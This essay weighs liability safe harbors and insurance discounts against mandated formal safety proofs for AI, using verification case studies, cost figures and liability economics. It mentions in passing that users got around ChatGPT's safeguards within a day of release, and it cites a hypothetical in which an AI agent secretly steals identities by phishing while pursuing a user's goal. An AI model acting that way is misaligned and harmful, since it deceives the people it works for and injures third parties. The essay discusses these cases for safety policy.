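# Liability Safe Harbors and Insurance Discounts as Alternatives to Mandatory Safety Proofs for AI

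## Proof mandates, the adoption gap and two softer levers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, usually with software that checks each step of the proof. Chip makers and software companies have used it for about two decades on components whose failure would be expensive. Some AI researchers favor a proof mandate, a legal rule that would let a firm deploy a powerful AI system only if it holds a verified guarantee that the system is safe.

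Two milder instruments encourage the same behavior. A legislature can offer a safe harbor, a rule that reduces or removes legal liability for those who meet a stated condition, in this case providing a proof. An insurer can charge less to cover a system when someone has proven a relevant property of it. With either instrument, a firm may still deploy without a proof, but it gives up the liability protection or the lower premium. Whether that would change what firms do depends on what a proof covers, what it costs, and how much of the harm from a failure the firm would have to pay for.

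### One proof and what it missed

Lean is a programming language in which one can write both a program and a proof about it. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, one of its core developers, used AI agents to build lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code over two months. The central specification fits on one line:

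decompress(compress(d)) = d, for every file d smaller than one gigabyte

The program is the pair of functions, and the proof derives the theorem from their definitions. Lean's kernel, a small component that just checks proofs, accepts the proof only if every step is valid. The theorem covers every file below the size limit, whereas tests would try only some of them.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post of April 2026, describes fuzzing the program, that is, running it on large numbers of random and malformed inputs. In more than 105 million runs, an AI agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a 156-byte archive that crashed the program. The archive's header gave a size of several exabytes, and the program tried to allocate that much memory. Nobody had proven anything about the code that reads headers, and the one-line specification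 does not mention them. The agent also found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on and every Lean proof assumes is correct.

A specification can also be too weak even where it applies. A compression program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the line above. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the textbook example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. The output [0, 0, 0] satisfies that requirement for any input, so the specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Professionals make such mistakes too. The same essay cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an AWS encryption library.

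Even the proof checker needs some scrutiny. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, that let a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Lean's developers have patched it, and its chief architect, de Moura, points out that users can export a proof and check it with independent software. Even when the checker works correctly, a court or insurer that wants to reward a proof has to read the specification and the list of assumptions, because the checker establishes only whether the specification follows from those assumptions.

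### What proofs can reach today

Proofs can now establish a good deal about ordinary software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-style operating system from MIT, down to the compiled bytes running on a detailed model of the processor. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can output only those words or one of a listed set of errors, whatever the timing of its eight processor cores and even if the power fails halfway. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee any output at all or rule out one process leaking data to another.

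Proofs are harder to produce for neural networks. Existing algorithms prove narrow properties, mostly of small networks or restricted classes of them. A common one is robustness, which means that the network gives an image the same label as every other image within a distance ε of it. Wing (2020) noted in *Trustworthy AI* that this is often not quite the property one wants. A car's vision system should tolerate a darkened or rotated picture, which a small numerical distance between pixels does not capture.

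Wing's notation also helps show why it is hard to prove properties of a large model. Traditional verification establishes M ⊨ P, meaning that program M has property P, often with an explicit description of the environment, written E, M ⊨ P. For a learned model, Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including data the model has not yet seen. Someone must then specify what unseen data will look like, and an error in that specification undermines the proof just as an error in P would. Some properties also have no formal definition. For example, nobody can yet express "this chatbot will never help a user build a weapon" in a form a proof checker accepts, let alone prove it.

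xv6 illustrates what could be proved about the software around a model, as opposed to the model itself. Its theorem guarantees that when a user runs an arbitrary, unverified program inside a sandbox, the kernel stays intact and the program cannot modify files, except through those already open to it when it started. The proof doesn't depend on what the program is, so in principle it could be an AI agent. But the program keeps access to the console, and the theorem doesn't constrain what it prints there, which is a large exception for an AI system whose main product is text.

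At present, rewarding proofs can therefore improve the safeguards around a model, but it cannot lead to a proof about the model's own behavior, because nobody can produce one, whatever the reward.

### What mandate advocates ask for

The strictest proposal comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They would require the developer of a potentially harmful AI system to prove that the system meets safety standards, and they compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it sells a new medicine. Enforcement would be automatic because the law would oblige every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that its chips cannot run code without an attached proof of compliance. Proofs are hard to find, but the scheme relies on their being easy to check (one checker for the proof language MetaMath takes 300 lines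 of Python), so society could let an untrusted AI write the proof and still trust the result.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in all models of a formal system has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it exists, and a capable adversary may find it. This reasoning applies only to the formal description of the machine, and lean-zip's runtime bug came from a part the description left out. It also doesn't provide proofs about today's models. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, and they expect AI to translate what networks have learned into conventional code that people can verify.

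*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible requirement. Its guarantee has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The paper argues that, above certain risk or capability thresholds, the burden of demonstrating such guarantees should fall on developers, as it does for aircraft and nuclear plants, but it does not draft a statute. To show why testing falls short, it notes that OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

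### Why firms would skip the proof

Both papers describe pressures that could lead firms to skip proofs, though neither explicitly predicts that they would. Dalrymple and colleagues call the cost of a safety measure a "safety tax" and observe that it gives developers an incentive to disregard the measure. Their example is thorough testing, which developers must pay for again with every new system. They hope proofs will reduce this burden, because verifying each additional system could cost much less once good specifications and scalable methods exist. Until then, the first developers to try would bear most of the expense. Tegmark and Omohundro stress rivalry. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them take care, but none wants to wait while competitors release their systems. They also point to externalities, which are harms to people outside the transaction that a firm has little commercial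 reason to consider.

A little algebra shows how these reasons combine. Let c be the full cost of a proof, including delay and sales lost to faster rivals. Let Δp be the amount by which the proof lowers the probability of an accident, H the total harm from that accident, and s the share of H that the firm expects to pay. Society gains from the proof when Δp·H exceeds c. The firm gains only when s·Δp·H exceeds c. The adoption gap, the difference between the verification that would benefit society and the verification that firms choose to pay for, consists of the cases in between:

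s·Δp·H < c < Δp·H

Suppose a $2 million proof removes a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident. The proof is worth having because it prevents $5 million in expected damage. But a firm that expects to pay only a fifth of the damage would save $1 million in expectation, so it rationally skips the proof. If the proof cost $6 million, skipping it would be right for society as well as the firm, so a low rate of verification is not by itself evidence of an adoption gap.

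Experience with ordinary software suggests that the gap is real and that c includes more than the proof. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, took ten years to develop, but few developers adopted it and most stayed with the unverified OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the obstacles. Applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting, verified code can run slower, and every new feature requires new proof work. The essay also describes a free-rider problem, in which a proof of a widely used open-source library would benefit all its users while the cost falls mainly on the maintainers. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* similarly argues that vendors lack good incentives to harden commercial products, such as the control software in utilities and the systems that small banks and hospitals buy.

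### What a proof costs

The standard historical figure for proof effort comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had verified by 2009. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a person-day per line of code. He observed that, at that rate, the bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would remove them. The seL4 team thought a second attempt might take 8 person-years. But the limited data suggest that effort grows with the square of a program's size. If so, Linux, which is about 4,000 times as large, would need well over 100 million person-years, even based on the 8-person-year estimate.

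AI has since cut the time needed to write some proofs. In February 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* described a compiler proof that took about 96 hours of AI-assisted work, where experts had needed several months for a comparable one. The AI followed a known proof strategy, and nobody logged the human hours. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested a general coding agent on all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. The agent could retry each lemma up to thirty times using feedback from the proof checker, and it proved them all without expert help. Earlier systems had managed between 12 and 48 percent on easier material. However, people had already written the lemma statements, and Iris's own proofs are public, so the model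 may have been trained on them. But the agent also proved 72 lemmas that no one had yet ported to Lean.

The xv6 project is the closest comparison to seL4. It took 102 days to get from the initial idea to a finished theorem, covering 6,657 lines of code not designed for verification, and it uncovered 11 bugs. If both authors worked every day, that would be 204 person-days, compared with thousands for seL4. The two theorems differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The machine-written proof is also much longer, with about 240 lines per line of code compared with seL4's 23, though nobody has to read it. The authors did have to design the plan and the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were roughly three times as long as their paper.

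Dollar estimates vary more. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by $12.60, one AI prover's average cost per problem, to get $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees alone, which it considers prohibitive. In *APAS-VERUS*, a July 2026 talk, Milnes reports about $4,300 per thousand executable lines for his own work with AI agents, compared with $843,750 for seL4 at the same salary. The difference is not all due to AI, because he was proving textbook algorithms, which are far more orderly than a kernel, and used a newer tool that automates much of the reasoning. Researchers have also begun working specifically on lowering the price. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports savings of up to 30.9 percent over the strongest competing method.

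Sources disagree about which part of verification remains expensive. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) says that proof development still accounts for most of the cost in projects like seL4. Milnes finds that the bottleneck is now reading specifications, and that a person must still review about a third of the lines. The xv6 experience also suggests this. If he is right, cheaper AI will reduce the part of c that comes from proving, but not the part that comes from deciding what to prove. The adoption gap would then narrow for components with simple specifications, such as a sandbox or a compression routine, well before it narrows for anything that deals with people.

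### Two levers: liability and insurance

Liability relief comes in several strengths, and the differences matter. Suppose a firm rents out an AI bookkeeping agent and has a proof that the agent's sandbox lets it write to only one folder. A client loses its records and sues the firm for $10 million. Full immunity would end the case and leave the client to bear the loss. Under a damages cap of, say, $2 million, the client could still win but would recover at most a fifth of its claim.

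An affirmative defense leaves more open to dispute. The firm escapes liability if it proves the facts the defense requires, such as that the proof was valid and that the firm deployed the version it had proven. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the firm took reasonable care, but the client can overturn that assumption, perhaps by showing that the firm knew of a flaw. The weakest protection is admissibility, which lets the firm put the proof in evidence and leaves the jury to decide how much weight to give it. Evidence of care matters mainly under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took too little care. It helps much less under strict liability, where the firm pays for the harm however careful it was, but immunity or a cap still applies in full.

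However strong the relief is, a legislature has to decide which harms it covers, and the specification gap makes this difficult. If relief covers only failures of the proven property, it is worth little, because a correctly proven property fails only when one of the proof's assumptions is false, for example because of a hardware fault or a bug in the checker. If relief covers every harm the system causes, firms have a reason to prove something easy and get relief for everything else. The bookkeeping firm could then use its proof about folders to get relief when the agent sends a forged invoice.

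Insurers face the same choice. In underwriting, an insurer assesses a risk and decides whether to cover it, on what conditions and at what price. A proof can affect each of these decisions. The insurer can charge less for a system with a proof, which leaves the firm free to compare the discount with the cost of the proof. It can also make a control a condition of cover, so that a firm without the verified sandbox gets no policy, or gets one that does not pay if the sandbox was off. Insurers have their own reason to like conditions, because they worry about moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss.

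The insurer can also refuse cover, either by turning the firm away or by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes a particular risk from the policy. For a small supplier whose customers insist on cover, refusal can work almost like a ban. But a developer can ignore it if it is rich enough to carry its own losses or has too few assets to pay a large judgment, unless a customer, a lender or the law requires the policy.

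## What liability relief and a premium discount are worth to a deployer

The bookkeeping firm can show what each lever is worth. All of its figures here are invented. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance that its AI agent causes a $10 million loss for which the firm must pay. Its expected liability is then

0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000 a year

The proof about the sandbox rules out failures, such as overwritten records, that account for 60 percent of that sum, so it saves the firm $120,000 a year even if the law gives no credit for proofs. The other $80,000 comes from failures outside the specification, such as forged invoices. A complete safe harbor, covering every harm the agent causes, would remove that too. Because the cost of proofs varies so widely, it helps to try two prices, $150,000 and $1 million a year, each including the cost of updating the proof when the software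 changes.

Now suppose the firm buys insurance, and the insurer expects to pay out 65 cents of every premium dollar in claims. The premium is $200,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $308,000. A 25 percent discount for the proof saves the firm about $77,000. The proof lowers expected claims by $120,000, but that saving goes to the insurer, which passes on only part of it. If the premium fell by 60 percent, as expected claims do, the firm would save about $185,000.

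| The firm's position | What the proof saves it each year | Net of a $150,000 proof | Net of a $1 million proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no relief | $120,000 | −$30,000 | −$880,000 |
| No insurance, complete safe harbor | $200,000 | +$50,000 | −$800,000 |
| Insurance with a 25 percent discount | $77,000 | −$73,000 | −$923,000 |
| Insurance priced fully by risk | $185,000 | +$35,000 | −$815,000 |
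| Complete safe harbor, insurance dropped | $308,000 | +$158,000 | −$692,000 |

The cheaper proof is worth buying for the firm if it brings the safe harbor, but not if it brings only the 25 percent discount, which would have to be about 49 percent to cover the proof's cost. The $1 million proof isn't worth buying under any of the incentives in the table.

More generally, let L be the firm's expected yearly liability, a the share of it that the proof removes, and c the yearly cost of the proof. An uninsured firm buys the proof without relief if a·L exceeds c, and with complete relief if L exceeds c. Relief therefore changes the decision only when

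a·L < c < L

which for this firm means a proof costing between $120,000 and $200,000. A $1 million proof needs a firm with at least $1 million in expected liability, or several firms that share the cost. If ten such deployers used the same sandbox, the proof would save them $1.2 million between them, and it would pay without either lever.

Relief can be worth more than L for two reasons. First, it can reduce the cost of defending claims. If each claim cost $1 million to defend, immunity would save the firm another $20,000 a year. An affirmative defense would save less because the firm must still pay lawyers to establish it. Second, the firm may dislike risk. A firm that willingly pays $308,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200,000 would value complete relief at $308,000 or more.

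### Who bears the other $80,000

Relief moves $80,000 a year in expected losses from the firm to its clients and anyone else the agent injures, without preventing any of the remaining harm. It also removes the firm's reason to fix the failures that the proof missed. Suppose a $30,000-a-year check on outgoing invoices would halve those losses. Without relief, the firm would buy the check because it would save $40,000 a year in liability, but with complete relief it would save nothing and wouldn't buy it.

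Liability relief may not even lead a firm to choose the better proof. A trivial proof might cost $20,000 and remove only 5 percent of the expected liability. If the law accepts either proof, each saves the firm the full $200,000, so the firm comes out $180,000 ahead with the trivial proof and $50,000 ahead with the thorough one. Relief adds (1 − a)·L to the value of a proof, and this amount is largest for the proofs that remove the least liability. A legislature can avoid this only by specifying which property a firm must prove, and it would have to do so for each kind of product.

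The $150,000 proof may not be worth buying from society's point of view. If the firm already pays for all the harm it causes, the proof prevents only $120,000 of harm a year, so a safe harbor that leads the firm to buy it wastes $30,000. Relief is useful only where there is an adoption gap. Suppose each accident did $20 million of damage and the firm still paid $10 million. The firm's costs and savings would stay the same, but the proof would now prevent $240,000 of harm a year and be well worth its price. The people injured by the remaining failures would bear all $160,000 of that harm, instead of half.

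### Care under negligence, strict liability and regulation

These effects follow a pattern that Steven Shavell worked out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which starts with accidents that victims can do nothing to prevent. Under negligence, injurers take due care to avoid liability, but when they decide how much of the activity to engage in, they ignore the accidents that still happen. Careful taxi drivers, for example, would charge fares that don't cover pedestrians' injuries, so passengers would take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident, so fares rise and both the level of care and the number of rides are right. When the victims are customers who know the risk, negligence works equally well because customers count the expected loss as part of the price.

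A complete safe harbor resembles a negligence rule under which a firm meets its entire duty of care by supplying the proof. The bookkeeping firm would leave the remaining $80,000 of losses out of its price, so it would sign up too many clients. Well-informed clients might insist on a lower price, but a stranger who pays a forged invoice has no chance to negotiate with the firm.

Attaching relief to a proof also means setting one standard for firms whose risks differ. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered a regulator who cannot tell how much harm each firm might do. The best single standard suits the average firm, so safer firms spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Under liability, each firm acts on what it knows about its own risk, but takes too little care if victims might not sue or it could not pay them in full.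 Unless liability is very weak, using both works better than regulation alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because the threat of liability leads riskier firms to exceed it.

In Shavell's numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard to combine with liability is $70. Nearly all the firms then spend more than $70, and by Shavell's formula the riskiest spend about $89. A safe harbor for firms that meet the standard would let them all spend only $70. The legislature could respond by raising the standard to $86.12, but in this example that does worse than liability with no standard. Shavell pointed out that meeting a regulation does not generally make a firm immune from liability,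 and thought this was consistent with his model.

His example also includes a case where liability relief would not reduce care. When assets are $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, liability is too weak to raise any firm's care above $86.12, so regulation alone does as well as regulation and liability combined.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

The largest AI risks may resemble that last case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If the firm has $1 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $1 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award. In Shavell's notation, a firm with assets y that has a probability p of causing harm h, and a probability q of facing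 a suit if it does, expects to pay

p · q · min(h, y)

Even if victims always sue, this firm bears only 2 percent of the expected harm. A proof that removed 60 percent of the risk would prevent $30 million of harm a year but save the firm $600,000. A complete safe harbor would save it another $400,000. The firm would therefore refuse a proof costing $2 million a year, with or without the safe harbor, even though the proof would prevent $15 of harm for every dollar spent.

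The $50 billion figure is below the estimated cost of some past disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States, and argues that no AI firm could cover damages on that scale.

Insurance discounts have little effect on such a firm because it has little reason to buy insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. For the AI developer, the share would be 98 percent. If insurers paid out 65 cents in claims per premium dollar, full cover would cost the firm about $77 million a year and relieve it of an expected loss of $1 million.

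Legislatures can require insurance, but its effect on safety depends on what insurers can observe. In Shavell's model, firms that must buy full cover take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and adjust the premium, but take none if insurers can't, because someone else pays for every accident. He contrasted safety devices, which an insurer might check easily, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which is much harder to assess. A proof is more like a safety device because an insurer can run the proof checker itself, although someone must still read the specification. Compulsory insurance might therefore work fairly well for proofs while weakening the incentive to take precautions that insurers can't observe.

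Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe exceeded one frontier AI firm's ability to pay, the others would cover the excess, each in proportion to a measure of its riskiness. This would give the firms a reason to monitor one another. But Friedman notes that the scheme depends on courts holding firms liable, so a broad safe harbor would undermine it.

Theory does not settle which liability rule makes a judgment-proof firm take more care. Shavell found that the problem of too little care is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. A safe harbor offers the same all-or-nothing reward. But Shavell assumed that taking care does not use up the firm's assets, and thought it would matter little if it did. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as a proof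 does, the firm takes more care under strict liability.

Shavell's work gives some support to mandates. When potential harm far exceeds a firm's assets, the effect of a rule that directly requires a precaution does not depend on what the firm can pay. He added that the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the regulator can design it, which is a serious limitation while nobody can prove how a large model will behave.

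### How a safe harbor can undercut an insurance discount

A liability insurer bases premiums on what its customer may have to pay, and a safe harbor can make that much less than the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance would "cease to accurately track risk" if companies escaped liability, for example through new safe harbors. They argued that requiring firms to buy insurance would not help because the policies would still cover only what the firms owed. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments as personal views.

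Even with the proof, the bookkeeping firm has a 0.8 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. Without liability relief, insurance priced by risk would cost about $123,000, and halving the remaining failures would save the firm about $62,000. With damages capped at $2 million, the premium would be about $25,000 and halving the failures would save only $12,000. The premium would still rise and fall with the risk, but by a fifth as much. With complete immunity, the firm would need cover only for legal costs, and a firm whose agent forged ten times as many invoices could pay the same premium. Weil and Arnold are therefore right about complete immunity.

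This argument doesn't apply to every kind of insurance. The premium for a policy that covers the firm's own losses, such as downtime or destroyed data, would still reflect the risk, because the firm bears those losses whether or not a court holds it liable. Clients could also insure themselves, and their insurers would price the risk, but clients can't repair the agent. Large clients might instead demand a contractual promise of compensation, which strangers can't do because they have no contract with the firm. If the safe harbor left such promises enforceable, the firm would still have a liability to insure.

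Weil and Arnold objected mainly to relief in exchange for transparency and outside evaluation, which they called "relatively light-touch measures". A proof that eliminates 60 percent of the expected loss is a more demanding condition and gives society more in return for the relief, but the conflict over the other 40 percent remains.

A deployer also can't add the full value of a premium discount to that of complete liability relief. A firm with complete relief drops its liability policy, so it has no premium to discount. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests a compromise in which firms that follow industry best practices get a safe harbor, while others can still sell their products and rely on insurance. If the best practice were a safety proof, firms with proofs would choose the safe harbor, and insurers would have few of them left to reward with a discount.

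### The liability AI firms face now

A safe harbor is worth at most the liability it removes, and American software companies have traditionally faced little, thanks to what Hyperdimensional calls a "liability wall". Companies sell software as-is and disclaim liability in contracts that customers can't negotiate. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, deals mostly with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development. Even where product liability applies, courts often follow the 1998 Third Restatement of Torts, a guide for judges, which assesses design defects by weighing risk against usefulness. This test is closer to negligence than to strict liability. AI companies can also use contracts to limit their liability. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

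If disclaimers defeated three-quarters of the claims against the bookkeeping firm, its expected liability would fall from $200,000 to $50,000. The proof and a complete safe harbor together would then save it at most $50,000, a third of the cost of the cheaper proof. To attract firms like this one with a safe harbor, a legislature would first have to increase their liability.

Courts may allow tort claims over AI even without a new statute. Hyperdimensional points out that no general American law shields software from tort claims, and that a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and was linked to car crashes. Plaintiffs have also sued Character.AI over a boy's suicide. A disclaimer in a developer's contract with its customer gives no obvious protection against claims by a stranger, who never agreed to it.

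Third parties harmed by an AI system may have trouble winning a negligence suit against its developer. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether the developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities through phishing emails. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims might be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer liable in such a case. Under current negligence law, a developer gains little from relief for a harm that victims can't prove was its fault, but it would gain much more under a law like SB 358.

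The European Union is moving toward strict liability for software with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers AI systems and cloud software, and a claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order firms to disclose evidence and presume a defect or a causal link unless the firm rebuts the presumption. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the directive abolishes the financial caps on liability.

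A proof could help a firm rebut a presumed defect in the component it covers, but it would not excuse the firm from liability for a defect elsewhere. The directive also narrows the defense that a defect arose after the product left the firm's control. As Legal 500 explains, a firm cannot use this defense if the defect came from software, including updates, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A proof of the original version therefore would not shield the firm from liability for a fault in an unverified update. The firm also owes no less if a hacker exploited a vulnerability in the product.

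The directive would still not help the bookkeeping firm's corporate clients, because only natural persons can claim under it. ActuIA notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Liability for the missing $10 million would continue to depend on contracts and national law. Member states are also at different stages of writing the directive into national law. In late October 2026, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. The old rules will still apply to older products, so the two regimes will overlap for about ten years.

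The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen are divided over whether to revive the rules. Italy has acted alone, and according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force there since 30 September 2026 lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant rebuts that presumption. It also lets the injured person sue the liability insurer directly.

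## Two proposals that make proof the condition of a safe harbor

Two proposals would make liability relief depend on a proof. *A formal methods safe harbor* (Wood, 2019), a master's thesis at MIT, offered device makers relief from prosecution by a consumer protection agency, a threat they already faced. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would first make the developers of the most capable AI systems pay for all the harm they cause, and then exempt systems that meet certain conditions.

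### Immunity from the Federal Trade Commission

Wood wrote about the Internet of Things, the light bulbs, cameras, routers and other devices that connect to a network. The *IoT Home Inspector Challenge* (2017), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, describes two incidents involving such devices. In October 2016, attackers used smart devices in "botnets", networks of hijacked machines, to disrupt the internet. In the other incident, hackers allegedly got into ASUS routers and left the owners a text file saying that anyone in the world could open their documents. The botnets show how an adoption gap arises, because much of the harm fell on people who had never bought the devices.

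Congress has given the FTC power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Poor security can meet this test, since someone buying a router has no way to inspect its code. The FTC can separately act against a firm for deception if the firm advertises security it does not provide.

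No general federal law lists the security measures that every firm must take, so the FTC decides what is reasonable case by case. DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) counted 47 FTC cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices. These cases typically end with an order requiring the firm to run a comprehensive security program. The FTC generally can't fine a firm for a first offense of this kind, but it can fine a firm that later breaks the order.

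Wood proposed making manufacturers immune from prosecution for unfairness if they use machine-checked proofs to guarantee safer, more secure devices. This immunity would not stop a deception case against a manufacturer that lied about its proofs, or a lawsuit by an injured customer.

The immunity is also worth little to most firms. Suppose a maker of smart plugs has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of facing an unfairness case, and the case would cost it $5 million in legal fees, outside assessments and lost sales. These numbers are invented, but they would make the immunity worth $5,000 a year. Milnes reported a cost of $4,300 per thousand lines for verifying textbook algorithms, and at that rate $5,000 would pay for about 1,200 lines. This might be worthwhile for a firm that ships the same small program in every product, or for a chip supplier that can spread the cost over many customers.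 But the real chance of a case may well be lower than 1 in 1,000, because the 47 cases include deception and come from many industries.

### Which flaws the proof must rule out

A regulator that rewards proofs needs a way to specify which properties count. Wood proposed using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of more than 900 types of software and hardware flaws. It would give the FTC and manufacturers a common vocabulary for describing which classes of vulnerability a manufacturer would defend against.

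Some entries in the catalogue are easy to turn into a specification. CWE-787, the out-of-bounds write, occurs when a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers often use this flaw to take over a device. A proof checker can check that every write lands inside the right block of memory. CWE-862, missing authorization, is harder to specify. It covers software that fails to check whether users may do what they ask, and proving its absence requires first writing down who is allowed to do what.

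The choice of classes matters a great deal. Mirai, the malware behind the October 2016 attacks, spread mainly by trying factory-set passwords. A camera proven free of out-of-bounds writes could still have joined the botnet, and if the immunity covered every kind of flaw, the FTC could not have brought an unfairness case against its manufacturer. The FTC could require proofs to cover a minimum set of classes, including default passwords, so that manufacturers could not earn immunity with a trivial proof. Choosing that set is easier for connected devices than for AI models, because security researchers have spent years cataloguing how ordinary software fails.

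To show that such proofs were possible, Wood presented a switch for a connected light bulb, with a formal proof that it was immune to certain types of software exploit. In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) described a light bulb controller that takes commands over an Ethernet card. They first built it from a commercial microcontroller running ordinary C code. Then they separately replaced the hardware and the software with versions written in the proof assistant Coq, and showed that each replacement worked with the conventional version of the other.

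*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021), which Wood also co-authored, presents a single machine-checked proof that covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor. Bugs often arise between layers because the developers of one layer make slightly different assumptions from the developers of the next. A proof that spans all the layers leaves a regulator with fewer assumptions to check. The lean-zip proof, by contrast, assumed that the Lean runtime was correct, and one of the bugs was in that runtime.

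### Raising the bar

Wood intended the safe harbor to change over time so that it kept encouraging stronger protections. Research since then suggests that the FTC could have raised its requirements considerably. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies all the software on a small server that changes one bit of stored information in response to authenticated network messages. By October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified xv6, a small but complete operating system kernel.

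Raising the requirements over time creates its own problems. A buyer may keep a smart lock for ten years. If the manufacturer loses its immunity when the requirements go up, it has to produce new proofs for old products, which makes the original immunity less valuable. If it keeps the immunity, the scheme gives it no reason to fix flaws in locks it has already sold. Manufacturers may also avoid attempting stronger proofs, because any success would show the FTC that it could require more of all of them.

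Software updates raise a similar problem, since a proof covers one version of the code. EPIC, an American privacy group, addressed this in comments on a proposed federal security label for connected devices by recommending periodic recertification and random audits. Both would suit a safe harbor based on proofs. EPIC also opposed giving firms that use the label any safe harbor in civil litigation, arguing that it would reduce consumer trust and firms' compliance with the label's criteria. Wood's proposal largely avoids this objection because customers could still sue.

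That is also why the relief is so modest. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy instead paired relief with greater liability. According to Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023), the strategy called for a law to stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all liability by contract, and for a safe harbor for companies that follow secure development practices. Those practices need not include proofs.

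### Strict liability for the most capable AI

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would increase liability much more. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Appendix C of his essay would treat creating or operating such a system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes the same treatment for frontier AI, and cites blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals as activities that already carry strict liability.

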